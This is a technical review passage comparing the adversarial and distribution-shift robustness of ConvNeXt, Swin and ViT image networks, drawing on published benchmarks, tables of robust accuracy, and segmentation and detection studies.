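They conclude that ConvNeXt's advantage diminishes with scale, and they used only ViTs for the larger runs. But ViT-L is larger than ConvNeXt-L, with about 300 million parameters against 198 million. Judging by the training totals, it also needs about 60 GFLOPs per image, against 34.4 for ConvNeXt-L. ConvNeXt gained 2.3 points per doubling of compute on ImageNet. At that rate, the difference in compute would account for about 1.8 points, or half of ViT-L's lead.

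ConvNeXt-L's score is also suspiciously low. The ARES-Bench ConvNeXt-L, trained without LAION-400M, has almost the same robust accuracy, 58.48%, under the stronger AutoAttack. The two networks took similar compute to train, about 4.9 units for AdvXL's and 5.3 for ARES-Bench's. So 400 million extra images apparently gave ConvNeXt-L no advantage over a good ImageNet recipe. The most likely reason seems to be that AdvXL's settings suit convolutional networks badly, since Wang and colleagues chose the design on ViT-B and report no separate search for ConvNeXt. It is also possible, but seems less likely, that convolutional networks benefit little from such data.

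Shrinking the images may be part of the problem. At 112 pixels, ConvNeXt's last grid has only 3 positions per side, so the outer 24 of the 49 weights in each 7x7 filter there cover only padding and learn nothing until fine-tuning. This can't be the whole explanation, since ConvNeXt-B had the same limitation and still beat ViT-B.

The small grid was a bigger obstacle for Swin, whose last stage would have had 3 by 3 tokens, fewer than fit in one 7 by 7 window. Wang and colleagues could not train Swin effectively without changing the network, so its absence from the large-scale results is not evidence about its robustness.

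### Masked pre-training on attacked images

Another approach is to get more from the ImageNet images themselves. *MIMIR* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) builds on the masked autoencoder, which hides 75% of an image's patches and learns to fill them in. An encoder turns the visible patches into features $z$, and a small decoder reconstructs the image from $z$. MIMIR adds one PGD step that changes the visible patches to make the reconstruction worse. The network still has to reproduce the clean image, so it learns to undo the attack. After 800 epochs, Xu and colleagues discard the decoder, add a classification layer to the encoder and begin ordinary adversarial training.

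The pre-training loss is

$$\mathrm{MSE}(x, \hat{x}) + \lambda\, I(x+\delta;\, z) ,$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction of the clean image $x$, MSE is the mean squared error, and $\delta$ is the perturbation. The mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Exact values are hard to compute for images, so Xu and colleagues use a statistical measure of dependence instead, with a weight $\lambda$ of 0.00001.

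They want the features to describe the image and ignore the attack. If $x$ and $\delta$ were independent, they argue, the information would split into two parts:

$$I(x+\delta;\, z) = I(x;\, z) + I(\delta;\, z) .$$

Reconstructing the clean image keeps $I(x; z)$ high, so a penalty on the total should reduce $I(\delta; z)$, the information about the attack in the features. This argument motivates the penalty but does not prove that it works. An attack computes $\delta$ from $x$, so the two are not independent, and even for independent quantities the left side can exceed the right.

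Pre-training did make ViT-S more robust. After 100 epochs of one-step adversarial training, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 31.4% when training started from random weights, 33.7% from ordinary classification weights, 35.6% from a masked autoencoder and 37.2% from MIMIR. In two-step runs, MIMIR's penalty alone raised accuracy from 36.9% to 38.2%. Changes to fine-tuning had a larger effect. Replacing PGD with APGD added 4.7 points, and training for 300 epochs instead of 100 added another 3.2.

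The next table compares the best MIMIR result for each network with a strong earlier result. The earlier results come from Liu and colleagues for Swin, Rebuffi and colleagues for the plain ViT-B, and Singh and colleagues for the rest.

| Network | Earlier (%) | MIMIR (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 44.04 | 46.16 | 2.12 |
| ViT-B | 53.50 | 54.28 | 0.78 |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 48.08 | 48.44 | 0.36 |
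| ViT-B, convolutional stem | 54.66 | 55.08 | 0.42 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 48.60 | 48.76 | 0.16 |
| Swin-B | 56.16 | 55.90 | −0.26 |
| Swin-L | 59.56 | 59.68 | 0.12 |

Xu and colleagues report a gain of 4 points for ViT-B, but they compare their network with one that scores 50.30% and leave out the better one by Rebuffi and colleagues. Only the plain ViTs gain more than half a point. Swin and ConvNeXt, which have less trouble learning from ImageNet, gain almost nothing. For ViT-S, the convolutional stem alone adds 4.0 points, MIMIR alone adds 2.1, and both together add 4.4, so the two methods seem to correct largely the same weakness.

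MIMIR may still save compute for Swin. The MIMIR Swin-L was fine-tuned for 100 epochs, whereas the ARES-Bench network trained for 300. Pre-training for 800 epochs with one attack step on a quarter of the patches takes roughly as much compute as 400 passes over full images. If fine-tuning used three attack steps, the total would be about 800 passes plus the decoder, compared with 1,200 for the ARES-Bench network.

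The method also suits transformers better in practice. A ViT accepts any number of tokens, so it can skip the hidden patches. For Swin, Xu and colleagues had to regroup the visible patches within windows. For ConvNeXt, they used sparse convolution, which handles the gaps left by hidden patches but saves less compute. They tried only the smallest ConvNeXt, so they had no ConvNeXt-L with the same pre-training to compare with their Swin-L.

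### Data volume and quality without adversarial training

AdvXL's larger datasets differ in quality as well as size. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these influences using 36 published models, with training sets of 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Their tests change colours, overlay geometric patterns, move objects onto artificial backgrounds, add noise or blur, and replace photographs with artistic versions. Unlike AutoAttack, these tests set no L-infinity limit on the changes and don't optimise them against the network's weights. None of the 36 models had adversarial training, so AutoAttack would probably reduce their accuracy to almost zero.

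Zimmerli and colleagues measure the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the change. Their joint fit, in percent, is

$$\text{success rate} = 137.67 - 0.46\log_{10}(\text{images}) - 12.53\log_{10}(\text{parameters}) .$$

Zimmerli and colleagues found that ten times as many parameters lower the attack success rate by 12.5 points, while ten times as much data lowers it by only 0.5. When the fit includes only data, the drop is 3.2 points, but most of this apparently comes from model size, because larger models usually have larger training sets. In AdvXL, a larger ViT gained almost nothing until it also had more data, so the trend Zimmerli and colleagues found is a poor guide to adversarial training.

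They also find that data quality can matter more than quantity. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images, and attacks on it succeeded 10.3% of the time. Two SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as much data were nearly as robust. At equal data volume, models trained on web-crawled images were about 6.6 points more vulnerable than the others. This comparison isn't controlled, because the groups also differ in architecture and training, and several of the other models were trained on ImageNet, the source of most test images.

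Architecture or training procedure can also outweigh scale. SwinV2-L, an updated Swin, has 198 million parameters and was trained on 14 million images. The formula predicts an attack success rate of about 30% for it, but the measured rate was 16.8%. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that Swin's design and training may compensate for its small datasets. The study included only two Swins and one ConvNeXt among its 36 models, so it can't show which design is better.

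### Robust CLIP encoders

Models can also learn from web-scale data through ordinary pre-training, which needs no adversarial attacks. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) took three CLIP image encoders of similar size, all trained on the two billion captioned images of LAION-2B, then adversarially trained each for only two epochs on ImageNet at radius 4/255.

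They used two methods. TeCoA trains the encoder to match each attacked image to the name of its class. FARE needs no labels and instead keeps the features of the attacked image close to those that the original encoder $\phi_{\text{orig}}$ gave the clean one:

$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 4/255}\, \|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x) - \phi(x+\delta)\|_2^2\Big] .$$

The table gives robust accuracy at 4/255 under AutoAttack's two APGD attacks. The encoders classify images from the 13 other datasets by matching them to class names, without training on those datasets.

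| Encoder | ImageNet, TeCoA (%) | ImageNet, FARE (%) | 13 datasets, TeCoA (%) | 13 datasets, FARE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, 32-pixel patches | 25.8 | 16.3 | 23.3 | 21.2 |
| ViT-B, 16-pixel patches | 31.9 | 20.0 | 26.4 | 23.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 35.3 | 23.4 | 31.8 | 28.4 |

ConvNeXt-B leads the better ViT by 3.4 points on ImageNet with either method, and by about 5 on the other datasets. Before adversarial training, its clean accuracy was 1.7 points higher on ImageNet and practically equal on the other datasets, so better starting features explain only part of the lead. The names of the published weights indicate that ConvNeXt-B was pre-trained on 13 billion samples, fewer than the 34 billion for the ViT with 32-pixel patches. Web-scale pre-training therefore did not remove ConvNeXt's advantage at this model size.

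The result depends somewhat on the task. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues also tested the encoders on identifying which of two images is more similar to a third. With TeCoA, ConvNeXt-B was the most robust on one dataset (81.9%, against 79.4% and 79.1% for the ViTs) and the least robust on another (26.8%, against 27.8% and 29.2%).

A broader comparison also favours ConvNeXt at moderate size. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) covers 40 pre-trained networks with 5 to 90 million parameters, adversarially fine-tuned on six small datasets with separately tuned settings. A ConvNeXt-B pre-trained on the labelled images of ImageNet-21K ranked first overall, ahead of every Swin and ViT. A ConvNeXt-B with CLIP pre-training came fourth among 80 combinations of network and training loss, although CLIP weights had harmed ViT-B in ARES-Bench. These rankings combine clean accuracy with accuracy under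 several kinds of attack and corruption, and they provide little evidence about networks the size of ViT-g.

### Why the largest robust networks are ViTs

ViTs probably hold the large-scale record mainly because researchers have tried few other architectures. AdvXL's billion-image runs include no ConvNeXt or Swin. Work on robust CLIP models is also biased toward ViTs. For example, *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) uses a ViT-B with 32-pixel patches, "following the practice of prior work", and its test of other networks adds only a ViT-B with 16-pixel patches.

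ViT is a good choice for such runs because most methods for web-scale training already support it, and it handles shrunken or partly hidden images with little modification. Training on these images saves compute, which can go into more data. These advantages make training more efficient, but they don't show that attention resists attacks better than convolution.

ViT may still benefit more from large datasets. Between AdvXL's two scales, ViT gained 9.7 points and ConvNeXt 4.3, and the difference in network size explains only part of that gap. A fairer test would train ConvNeXt-XL on LAION-400M, because its 60.9 GFLOPs are close to ViT-L's 60. The test could include Swin by using 4 by 4 windows and 128-pixel images, which give grids of 32, 16, 8 and 4 tokens per side. Each network would need its own search for settings, and AutoAttack would have to replace PGD-20. One such ConvNeXt-XL run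 would take about 1.7 times the compute of the ARES-Bench Swin-L, so a group that can already train the leaderboard's best networks could run the experiment.

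## Robustness to other attacks, natural changes and other tasks

The leaderboard tests networks on the kind of attack they trained against, and there the ARES-Bench Swin-B leads the ARES-Bench ConvNeXt-B by 0.34 points. Under two other limits on the attacker, Swin-B's lead grows to about 3 points, and a ViT that trails both networks on the leaderboard scores well above both.

### Attacks under L2 and L1 limits

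Singh and colleagues tested networks under limits that none of them had met in training. The L2 and L1 norms measure the total size of a change $\delta$ instead of its largest entry:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}\,, \qquad \|\delta\|_1 = \textstyle\sum_i |\delta_i| .$$

The radii were 2 for L2 and 75 for L1, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. The next table shows how many of the 150,528 colour values an attacker can change if each changes by the same given amount.

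| Change per value, in steps of 1/255 | L-infinity, 4/255 | L2, radius 2 | L1, radius 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 150,528 | 16,256 | 4,781 |
| 8 | none | 4,064 | 2,390 |
| 40 | none | 162 | 478 |
| 255 | none | 4 | 75 |

The L-infinity attack makes small changes across the whole image, while the other two can make large changes in a few places. Training at L-infinity radius 4/255 does not include such large changes. All scores below come from AutoAttack on the RobustBench images.

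| Network | Trained by | L-infinity (%) | L2 (%) | L1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, convolutional stem | Singh and colleagues | 54.7 | 56.3 | 32.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | Singh and colleagues | 56.1 | 49.1 | 23.3 |
| Swin-B | Liu and colleagues | 56.2 | 47.9 | 23.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Liu and colleagues | 55.8 | 44.7 | 21.2 |
| XCiT-L12 | Debenedetti and colleagues | 47.6 | 49.4 | 23.7 |
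| RobArch-L | Peng and colleagues | 48.9 | 39.5 | 14.7 |

ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B were trained with the same number of epochs and attack steps. ViT-B is 1.5 points behind ConvNeXt-B under the limit they were trained for, but 7.2 points ahead under L2 and 8.7 ahead under L1. Someone who can't predict the attacker's limit therefore has a much better reason to choose ViT-B than to choose ConvNeXt-B for its leaderboard position.

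Swin-B leads the ARES-Bench ConvNeXt-B by 3.2 points under L2 and 2.7 under L1. Both gaps are about three standard errors, so the choice of test images probably doesn't explain them, but the training recipe could. Singh and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt-B with the same patch stem for only 50 epochs, and it reached 48.5% under L2 and 23.7% under L1, about level with Swin-B. ConvNeXt-B thus gained 3.8 points under L2 from a different recipe, which is more than Swin-B's lead.

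Two networks with similar robustness to L-infinity attacks can differ widely under other attacks. In an older comparison, the ResNet-50 and ViT-S that Bai and colleagues trained are only 1 point apart under L-infinity. Under L2, the ResNet-50 has a robust accuracy of 18.2% and the ViT-S 41.4%, and under L1 the figures are 3.9% and 21.8%. Convolution alone can't explain these gaps, because an isotropic ConvNeXt does about as well as a ViT.

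### The stem and the augmentation

At the small size, the choice of stem matters far more than the choice between attention and convolution. These networks were all trained with the full 300-epoch recipe of Singh and colleagues.

| Network | L2, patch stem (%) | L2, convolutional stem (%) | L1, patch stem (%) | L1, convolutional stem (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 38.0 | 48.4 | 14.9 | 24.5 |
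| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 36.6 | 49.2 | 14.9 | 27.9 |
| ViT-S | 37.5 | 50.4 | 15.1 | 26.7 |

The stem adds 10 to 13 points under both limits, but only 0.9 points to ConvNeXt-T under L-infinity. With the same stem, ViT-S and the isotropic ConvNeXt-S score within about a point of each other. ViT-B's large lead over ConvNeXt-B may therefore come from its fixed grid rather than its attention, but nobody has trained an isotropic ConvNeXt-B to check.

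The stem's benefit also depends on the rest of the recipe. The next table follows ConvNeXt-T under L2 as the recipe changes.

| Training, each change added to those above it | Patch stem (%) | Convolutional stem (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random start, random crops, 50 epochs | 28.9 | 40.2 |
| Warm start | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| Heavy augmentation | 38.1 | 47.8 |
| 300 epochs instead of 50 | 38.0 | 48.4 |

After a warm start with random crops, the networks with the two stems scored the same. Heavy augmentation then lowered the patch-stem network's score and raised the other's. The same augmentation raised the patch-stem network's L-infinity accuracy by 4.9 points, so a change that looks like a clear improvement on the leaderboard made the network more vulnerable to another attack. The ConvNeXt-T that Debenedetti and colleagues trained with light augmentation fits this pattern, scoring 4.2 points lower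 than the patch-stem network of Singh and colleagues under L-infinity attacks but 7.3 points higher under L2 attacks.

The stem helps less at size B, where it adds 1.5 points to ConvNeXt-B under L2 and 1.1 under L1 after 50 epochs. Training ConvNeXt-B for 250 epochs instead of 50 lowers its score by about a point under each norm, while ViT-B improves with the extra training.

Nobody knows why the convolutional stem helps so much. Singh and colleagues gave ConvNeXt-T a stem of two convolutions that each halve the grid, and varied the size of the first filter. L2 accuracy was 38.8% with a 7x7 filter, 44.2% with 5x5 and 47.8% with 3x3. But these stems started from random weights, and the gap between 5x5 and 3x3 almost disappeared when both networks had full ordinary training first. Overlap between patches is not enough here either, since a single 7x7 convolution that shrinks the grid fourfold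 gave 38.4%, within 0.3 points of the patch stem. InternImage-T also lost L1 and L2 robustness when a patch stem replaced its own.

These scores measure protection that the networks gained as a side effect of training against other attacks. Someone who expects L2 attacks should train against them. Training against several norms at once is also possible, but Singh and colleagues note that it gives worse results under each norm than training for that norm alone.

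### Twice the radius

Doubling the L-infinity radius changes the ranking much less. Accuracy for the ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem falls by a larger amount with each increase of 2/255 in the radius. It has 66.9% accuracy at 2/255, 56.1% at 4/255, 43.8% at 6/255 and 30.4% at 8/255.

To improve the score at 8/255, Singh and colleagues took networks trained at 4/255 and continued adversarial training at the larger radius for 25 epochs. The XCiTs and the ResNet-50 in the table were trained at 8/255 from the start.

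| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 54.9 | 19.7 |
| XCiT-S12 | 63.5 | 25.0 |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 67.5 | 28.2 |
| XCiT-L12 | 69.2 | 28.7 |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 68.6 | 29.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | 71.7 | 33.2 |

At 8/255, ConvNeXt-T leads ViT-S by 1.4 points, the same as at 4/255. ConvNeXt-B leads XCiT-L12 by 4.5 points. The extra fine-tuning explains little of that lead, because the 250-epoch ConvNeXt-B already beat XCiT-L12 with 30.4% robust accuracy without any training at 8/255. The study includes no Swin results at this radius.

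ConvNeXt's lead over XCiT shrinks on other datasets. After further fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ConvNeXt-B has a robust accuracy of 58.2% and XCiT-L12 57.6%. On CIFAR-100, XCiT-L12 leads by 35.1% to 34.2%. ConvNeXt-B's advantage on these two datasets is mainly in clean accuracy, where it leads by 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.1 on CIFAR-100. On Flowers-102, whose images are as large as ImageNet's, the smaller ConvNeXt-T still leads XCiT-S12 by 3 points in robust accuracy.

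### Natural changes to the images

Most images that a deployed classifier gets wrong have not been altered by an attacker. Liu and colleagues tested the ARES-Bench networks on ten datasets. Three resemble the training images, and the other seven differ from them in viewpoint, style or image quality.

| Test set | What differs from the training images | ConvNeXt-L, ordinary training | ConvNeXt-L, adversarial training | Swin-L, adversarial training |
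|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | nothing | 84.3 | 78.1 | 78.7 |
| ImageNet-V2 | newly collected photographs | 74.2 | 66.2 | 66.9 |
| ImageNet-Real | revised labels | 88.5 | 84.6 | 84.9 |
| ObjectNet | backgrounds, rotations, viewpoints | 27.1 | 17.7 | 18.2 |
| ImageNet-A | photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 fails on them | 41.3 | 14.1 | 18.1 |
| ImageNet-R | paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 53.5 | 59.4 | 57.3 |
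| ImageNet-V | viewpoints chosen to cause errors | 22.0 | 12.8 | 11.6 |
| ImageNet-C | noise, blur, weather, digital damage | 55.4 | 40.7 | 43.4 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | artificially altered style | 23.9 | 25.2 | 25.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | black and white sketches | 40.1 | 45.1 | 42.9 |
| Average | | 51.0 | 44.4 | 44.7 |

All figures are accuracies in percent except those for ImageNet-C, which are 100 minus the error relative to that of AlexNet, an older network. Adversarial training lowers ConvNeXt-L's average by 6.6 points. The three familiar datasets raise the average, but the drop is about the same on the seven changed datasets alone, from 37.6 to 30.7.

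The average combines losses on some datasets with gains on others. With adversarial training, ConvNeXt-L loses 27 points on ImageNet-A and 15 on ImageNet-C, but gains 5 or 6 points on renditions and sketches. Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to the network relying less on texture and more on shape. They filtered fine detail out of images and found that adversarially trained networks needed less of it to classify correctly. A sketch keeps an object's outline and discards its texture, so a network that relies on shape should do well on it. Relying on shape doesn't help with an unusual viewpoint, which changes the outline too.

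Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L have almost the same average but differ on individual test sets. At sizes S, B and L, ConvNeXt beats Swin by 1.2 to 3.3 points on ImageNet-R (renditions) and by 2.2 to 4.3 points on ImageNet-Sketch. These test sets have 30,000 and 50,000 images, so sampling error is small. ConvNeXt-B already had such a lead over Swin-B after ordinary training, and adversarial training narrowed it. Swin is better on ImageNet-C at all three sizes, by 0.5 to 2.7 points.

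Swin-L's 4-point lead on ImageNet-A could come from extra data rather than the architecture. Swin-B leads ConvNeXt-B there by only 0.9 points. Swin-L may have started adversarial training from ImageNet-21K weights, and ordinary pre-training on ImageNet-21K raises ConvNeXt-L's score on this dataset from 41.3% to 59.8%.

ViT appears to be an exception, because adversarial training raises ViT-B's average from 35.8 to 39.1. Liu and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples act as data augmentation, which ViT needs more than networks with more built-in structure do. Much of the rise is probably due to a weak baseline, since their normally trained ViT-B has a clean accuracy of only 75.8%, while a good recipe gives about 82%. They also tested a ViT-B with masked-autoencoder pre-training, and its average of 48.1 is 9 points higher than that of the adversarially trained ViT-B.

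### The clean accuracy that robust networks give up

Bunzel found an average loss of 8.5 points on clean images across 30 ImageNet models, out of the 186 robust models in VanillaBench. Bunzel compared each with a model of the same or closest architecture, and the loss looks larger against other reference models.

| Reference for the ImageNet models | Reference accuracy (%) | Mean gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
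| Best normally trained model | 91.0 | −17.9 |
| Median normally trained model | 82.6 | −9.5 |
| Same or closest architecture, trained normally | varies | −8.5 |

Only the last row comes close to isolating the drop caused by adversarial training. The first row also includes the advantage of larger networks and more data. Bunzel tried to exclude models that used extra data, but the best score stayed at 91.0%, so the filter probably missed some.

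The mean over 30 models also includes old and weak ones. Robust ImageNet models from 2019 average 62.6% clean accuracy, and those from 2024 average 77.4%. The ten most robust models average 77.9%, about 4.6 points below the median normally trained model. Individual models range from 20.5 points below to 0.4 points above the reference model with the matched architecture. Bunzel matched the architectures by hand from published figures, and a weak reference can make the loss of accuracy look small. The one model that beat its reference is therefore poor evidence that robustness is possible without losing clean accuracy.

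VanillaBench does not compare Swin with ConvNeXt. The scores of Liu and colleagues on the full validation set allow a cleaner comparison, because one group tested each network with both ordinary and adversarial training. Adversarial training lowers ConvNeXt's score by 7.1 points at size S and 6.7 at size B, and Swin's by 7.4 and 6.6, so the two designs lose about the same amount. ConvNeXt-L loses slightly less, 6.2 points. ARES-Bench has no Swin-L with ordinary training on ImageNet alone.

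Whether the price is worth paying depends on how often attacks occur. ConvNeXt-B has a clean accuracy of 83.8% after ordinary training and 77.1% after adversarial training. Suppose that attacks at radius 4/255 reduce the normal network to zero and the robust one to 55.8%. If a share $q$ of the images carry such attacks, the robust network is right more often when

$$77.1(1-q) + 55.8\,q > 83.8(1-q),$$

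which holds once $q$ exceeds about 11%. The threshold is lower if an error under attack does more harm than an ordinary one, as it often would in a security system.

### Comparison with human judgements

Because a robust network ignores changes too small for people to notice, it might also place the boundaries between categories where people do. Reznik and colleagues tested this with images that two robust networks classify differently, using the ARES-Bench ResNet-101, ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L.

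They made the images with BigGAN, a network that generates pictures from a list of numbers. For each pair of classifiers, they chose two different categories $A$ and $B$ and searched for an image $x$ that minimizes

$$-\log p_1(A \mid x) - \log p_2(B \mid x),$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two classifiers' probabilities. A low value means that the first network confidently sees, say, a lion where the second sees a race car. The search used only the classifiers' outputs and no gradients. With six pairs of networks, 56 ordered pairs of categories and three images for each combination, the set has 1,008 images.

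Sixty people each judged 168 images. For each image, they chose between the two categories and rated their confidence. Each image received ten judgements.

| Network | Agreement with people on images made to target it (%) | Confidence-weighted agreement |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3 | 0.102 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8 | 0.148 |
| Swin-L | 49.3 | 0.074 |
| ViT-B | 48.6 | 0.021 |

Guessing would give 50% in the first column and 0 in the second. Each person's choice matched the majority of the other participants 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the images were not simply ambiguous. Even on images where all ten people agreed, the networks still scored near 50%.

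The four agreement scores must average 50%, because the two networks targeted by each image give opposite answers and each human choice matches exactly one of them. One network could still have scored far above the rest. In simulations by Reznik and colleagues, a network with human-like preferences reached 85% or more. The result therefore shows that none of the four is much closer to people than the others, but the average alone does not measure how far they all are from people.

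Seventeen other robust networks from RobustBench allow an independent comparison with people, because the images were made without them. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The more robust of these networks did not agree with people more often. The 14-point gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs, since the search selected images on which robust networks disagree.

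There are slight signs of a difference between architectures. Confidence-weighted agreement was significantly above chance only for the two convolutional networks, though no two networks differed significantly. On images made to target other networks, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L both scored significantly higher than Swin-L and ViT-B on this measure. But each of these scores comes from a different set of images, and there is only one trained copy of each network. Reznik and colleagues decline to attribute the differences to architecture. Only ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L are closely matched in training and size, and a single pair is weak evidence that convolution makes a network more human-like.

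### Semantic segmentation

Many vision systems use an ImageNet classifier as a backbone to extract features and add layers for another task, such as semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a category. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) studied how to attack segmentation models and how to train them to resist attacks in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*.

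Attacking a segmentation network is harder than attacking a classifier because the attack has to change the decision at more than 100,000 pixels. The usual cross-entropy loss works badly because its gradient is largest at pixels the network already gets very wrong, so the attack concentrates on those instead of the pixels that are still correct. Croce and colleagues use three losses that reduce or remove the influence of pixels already wrong, and keep the result that is worst for the network. For each loss, the search starts at twice the permitted radius and shrinks to the permitted one. On one robust network at radius 12/255, the best earlier attack left 45.3% of pixels correct, and the new combination left 28.1%.

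In semantic segmentation experiments on the Pascal-VOC dataset, the starting weights mattered more than in classification. With a ConvNeXt-T backbone trained only on clean images, 50 epochs of two-step adversarial training gave 2.6% pixel accuracy under attacks of radius 4/255. Starting from an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-T gave 86.7%. With five attack steps and 300 epochs, the clean start matched the robust start's 50-epoch result. A robust backbone thus mainly saves training time, as a warm start does for classifiers.

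The next table compares backbones, all adversarially trained before and during segmentation training. Each cell gives pixel accuracy and mean intersection over union (mIoU), in that order, in percent. A category's intersection over union is the number of pixels that both the network and the true labels assign to it, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. mIoU is the average over categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones.

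| Dataset | Backbone and added layers | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal-VOC | ResNet-50, PSPNet | 90.6, 68.9 | 81.5, 47.7 | 50.6, 11.2 |
| Pascal-VOC | ConvNeXt-T, UPerNet | 92.7, 75.2 | 88.6, 64.9 | 71.7, 34.6 |
| Pascal-VOC | ConvNeXt-S, UPerNet | 93.1, 76.6 | 89.1, 66.0 | 71.0, 36.4 |
| ADE20K | ViT-S, Segmenter | 69.1, 28.7 | 55.3, 14.9 | 33.3, 5.3 |
| ADE20K | ConvNeXt-T, UPerNet | 70.5, 31.7 | 55.5, 17.2 | 26.4, 4.9 |

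ConvNeXt-T beats ResNet-50 by 17 points of mIoU at the training radius. On ADE20K, a harder dataset with more categories, it matches ViT-S in pixel accuracy at 4/255 and has 2.3 points more mIoU. At 8/255, which neither network was trained for, ViT-S leads by 6.9 points of pixel accuracy. In classification, ViT also did better than ConvNeXt under attack limits not used in training. The layers added to the backbones differ in both segmentation comparisons, so the backbones may not explain all of the difference in results.

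### Object detection

Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, avoided that problem by putting two backbones into the same three detectors. A detector draws a box around each object and names it. The score is AP50, an average precision in which a box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of their combined area. They trained the detectors on MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with 80 categories, and attacked their category predictions with 20-step PGD at radius 4/255.

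| Detector | Clean AP50, ResNet-50 | Clean AP50, ConvNeXt-T | Attacked AP50, ResNet-50 | Attacked AP50, ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 49.3 | 55.4 | 25.5 | 32.4 |
| FCOS | 46.6 | 53.8 | 25.2 | 31.7 |
| DN-DETR | 49.1 | 52.0 | 27.7 | 32.0 |

ConvNeXt-T raises scores under attack by 4.3 to 6.9 points. With either backbone, the choice of detector changes the score by at most 2.5 points, although the three detectors work very differently. Adversarial training of the backbone on ImageNet matters as much as its design. Scores under attack were 7 to 9 points lower with a ResNet-50 pretrained only on clean images.

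The ConvNeXt-T backbone started with 48.8% robust accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 36.4% for the ResNet-50. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to ConvNeXt's modern architecture, including its larger filters and fewer activations. But part of that difference between the classifiers comes from training, and a detector inherits the effects of its backbone's training. Their result is therefore good evidence for using a more robust backbone, but weaker evidence for ConvNeXt's block in particular.

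They also moved computation from the detection layers into the backbone by adding three blocks to ConvNeXt-T and shrinking the other layers. AP50 under attack rose by 0.8 to 1.6 points across the three detectors, with no loss of speed.

The attack is weaker than AutoAttack, which Li and colleagues found too slow for detectors, so the true scores may be lower. The scores also depend heavily on the attack's step size. Smaller steps reduced one earlier defence's AP50 on the Pascal-VOC dataset from the reported 41.5 to 0.7.

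Neither the segmentation study nor the detection study includes a robust Swin. Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B would be the natural pair to test, because they are nearly equal in size and both are available with the same ARES-Bench training. Testing each in the same detector, with the same added layers and several training runs, would show whether their near tie on ImageNet carries over to other tasks.
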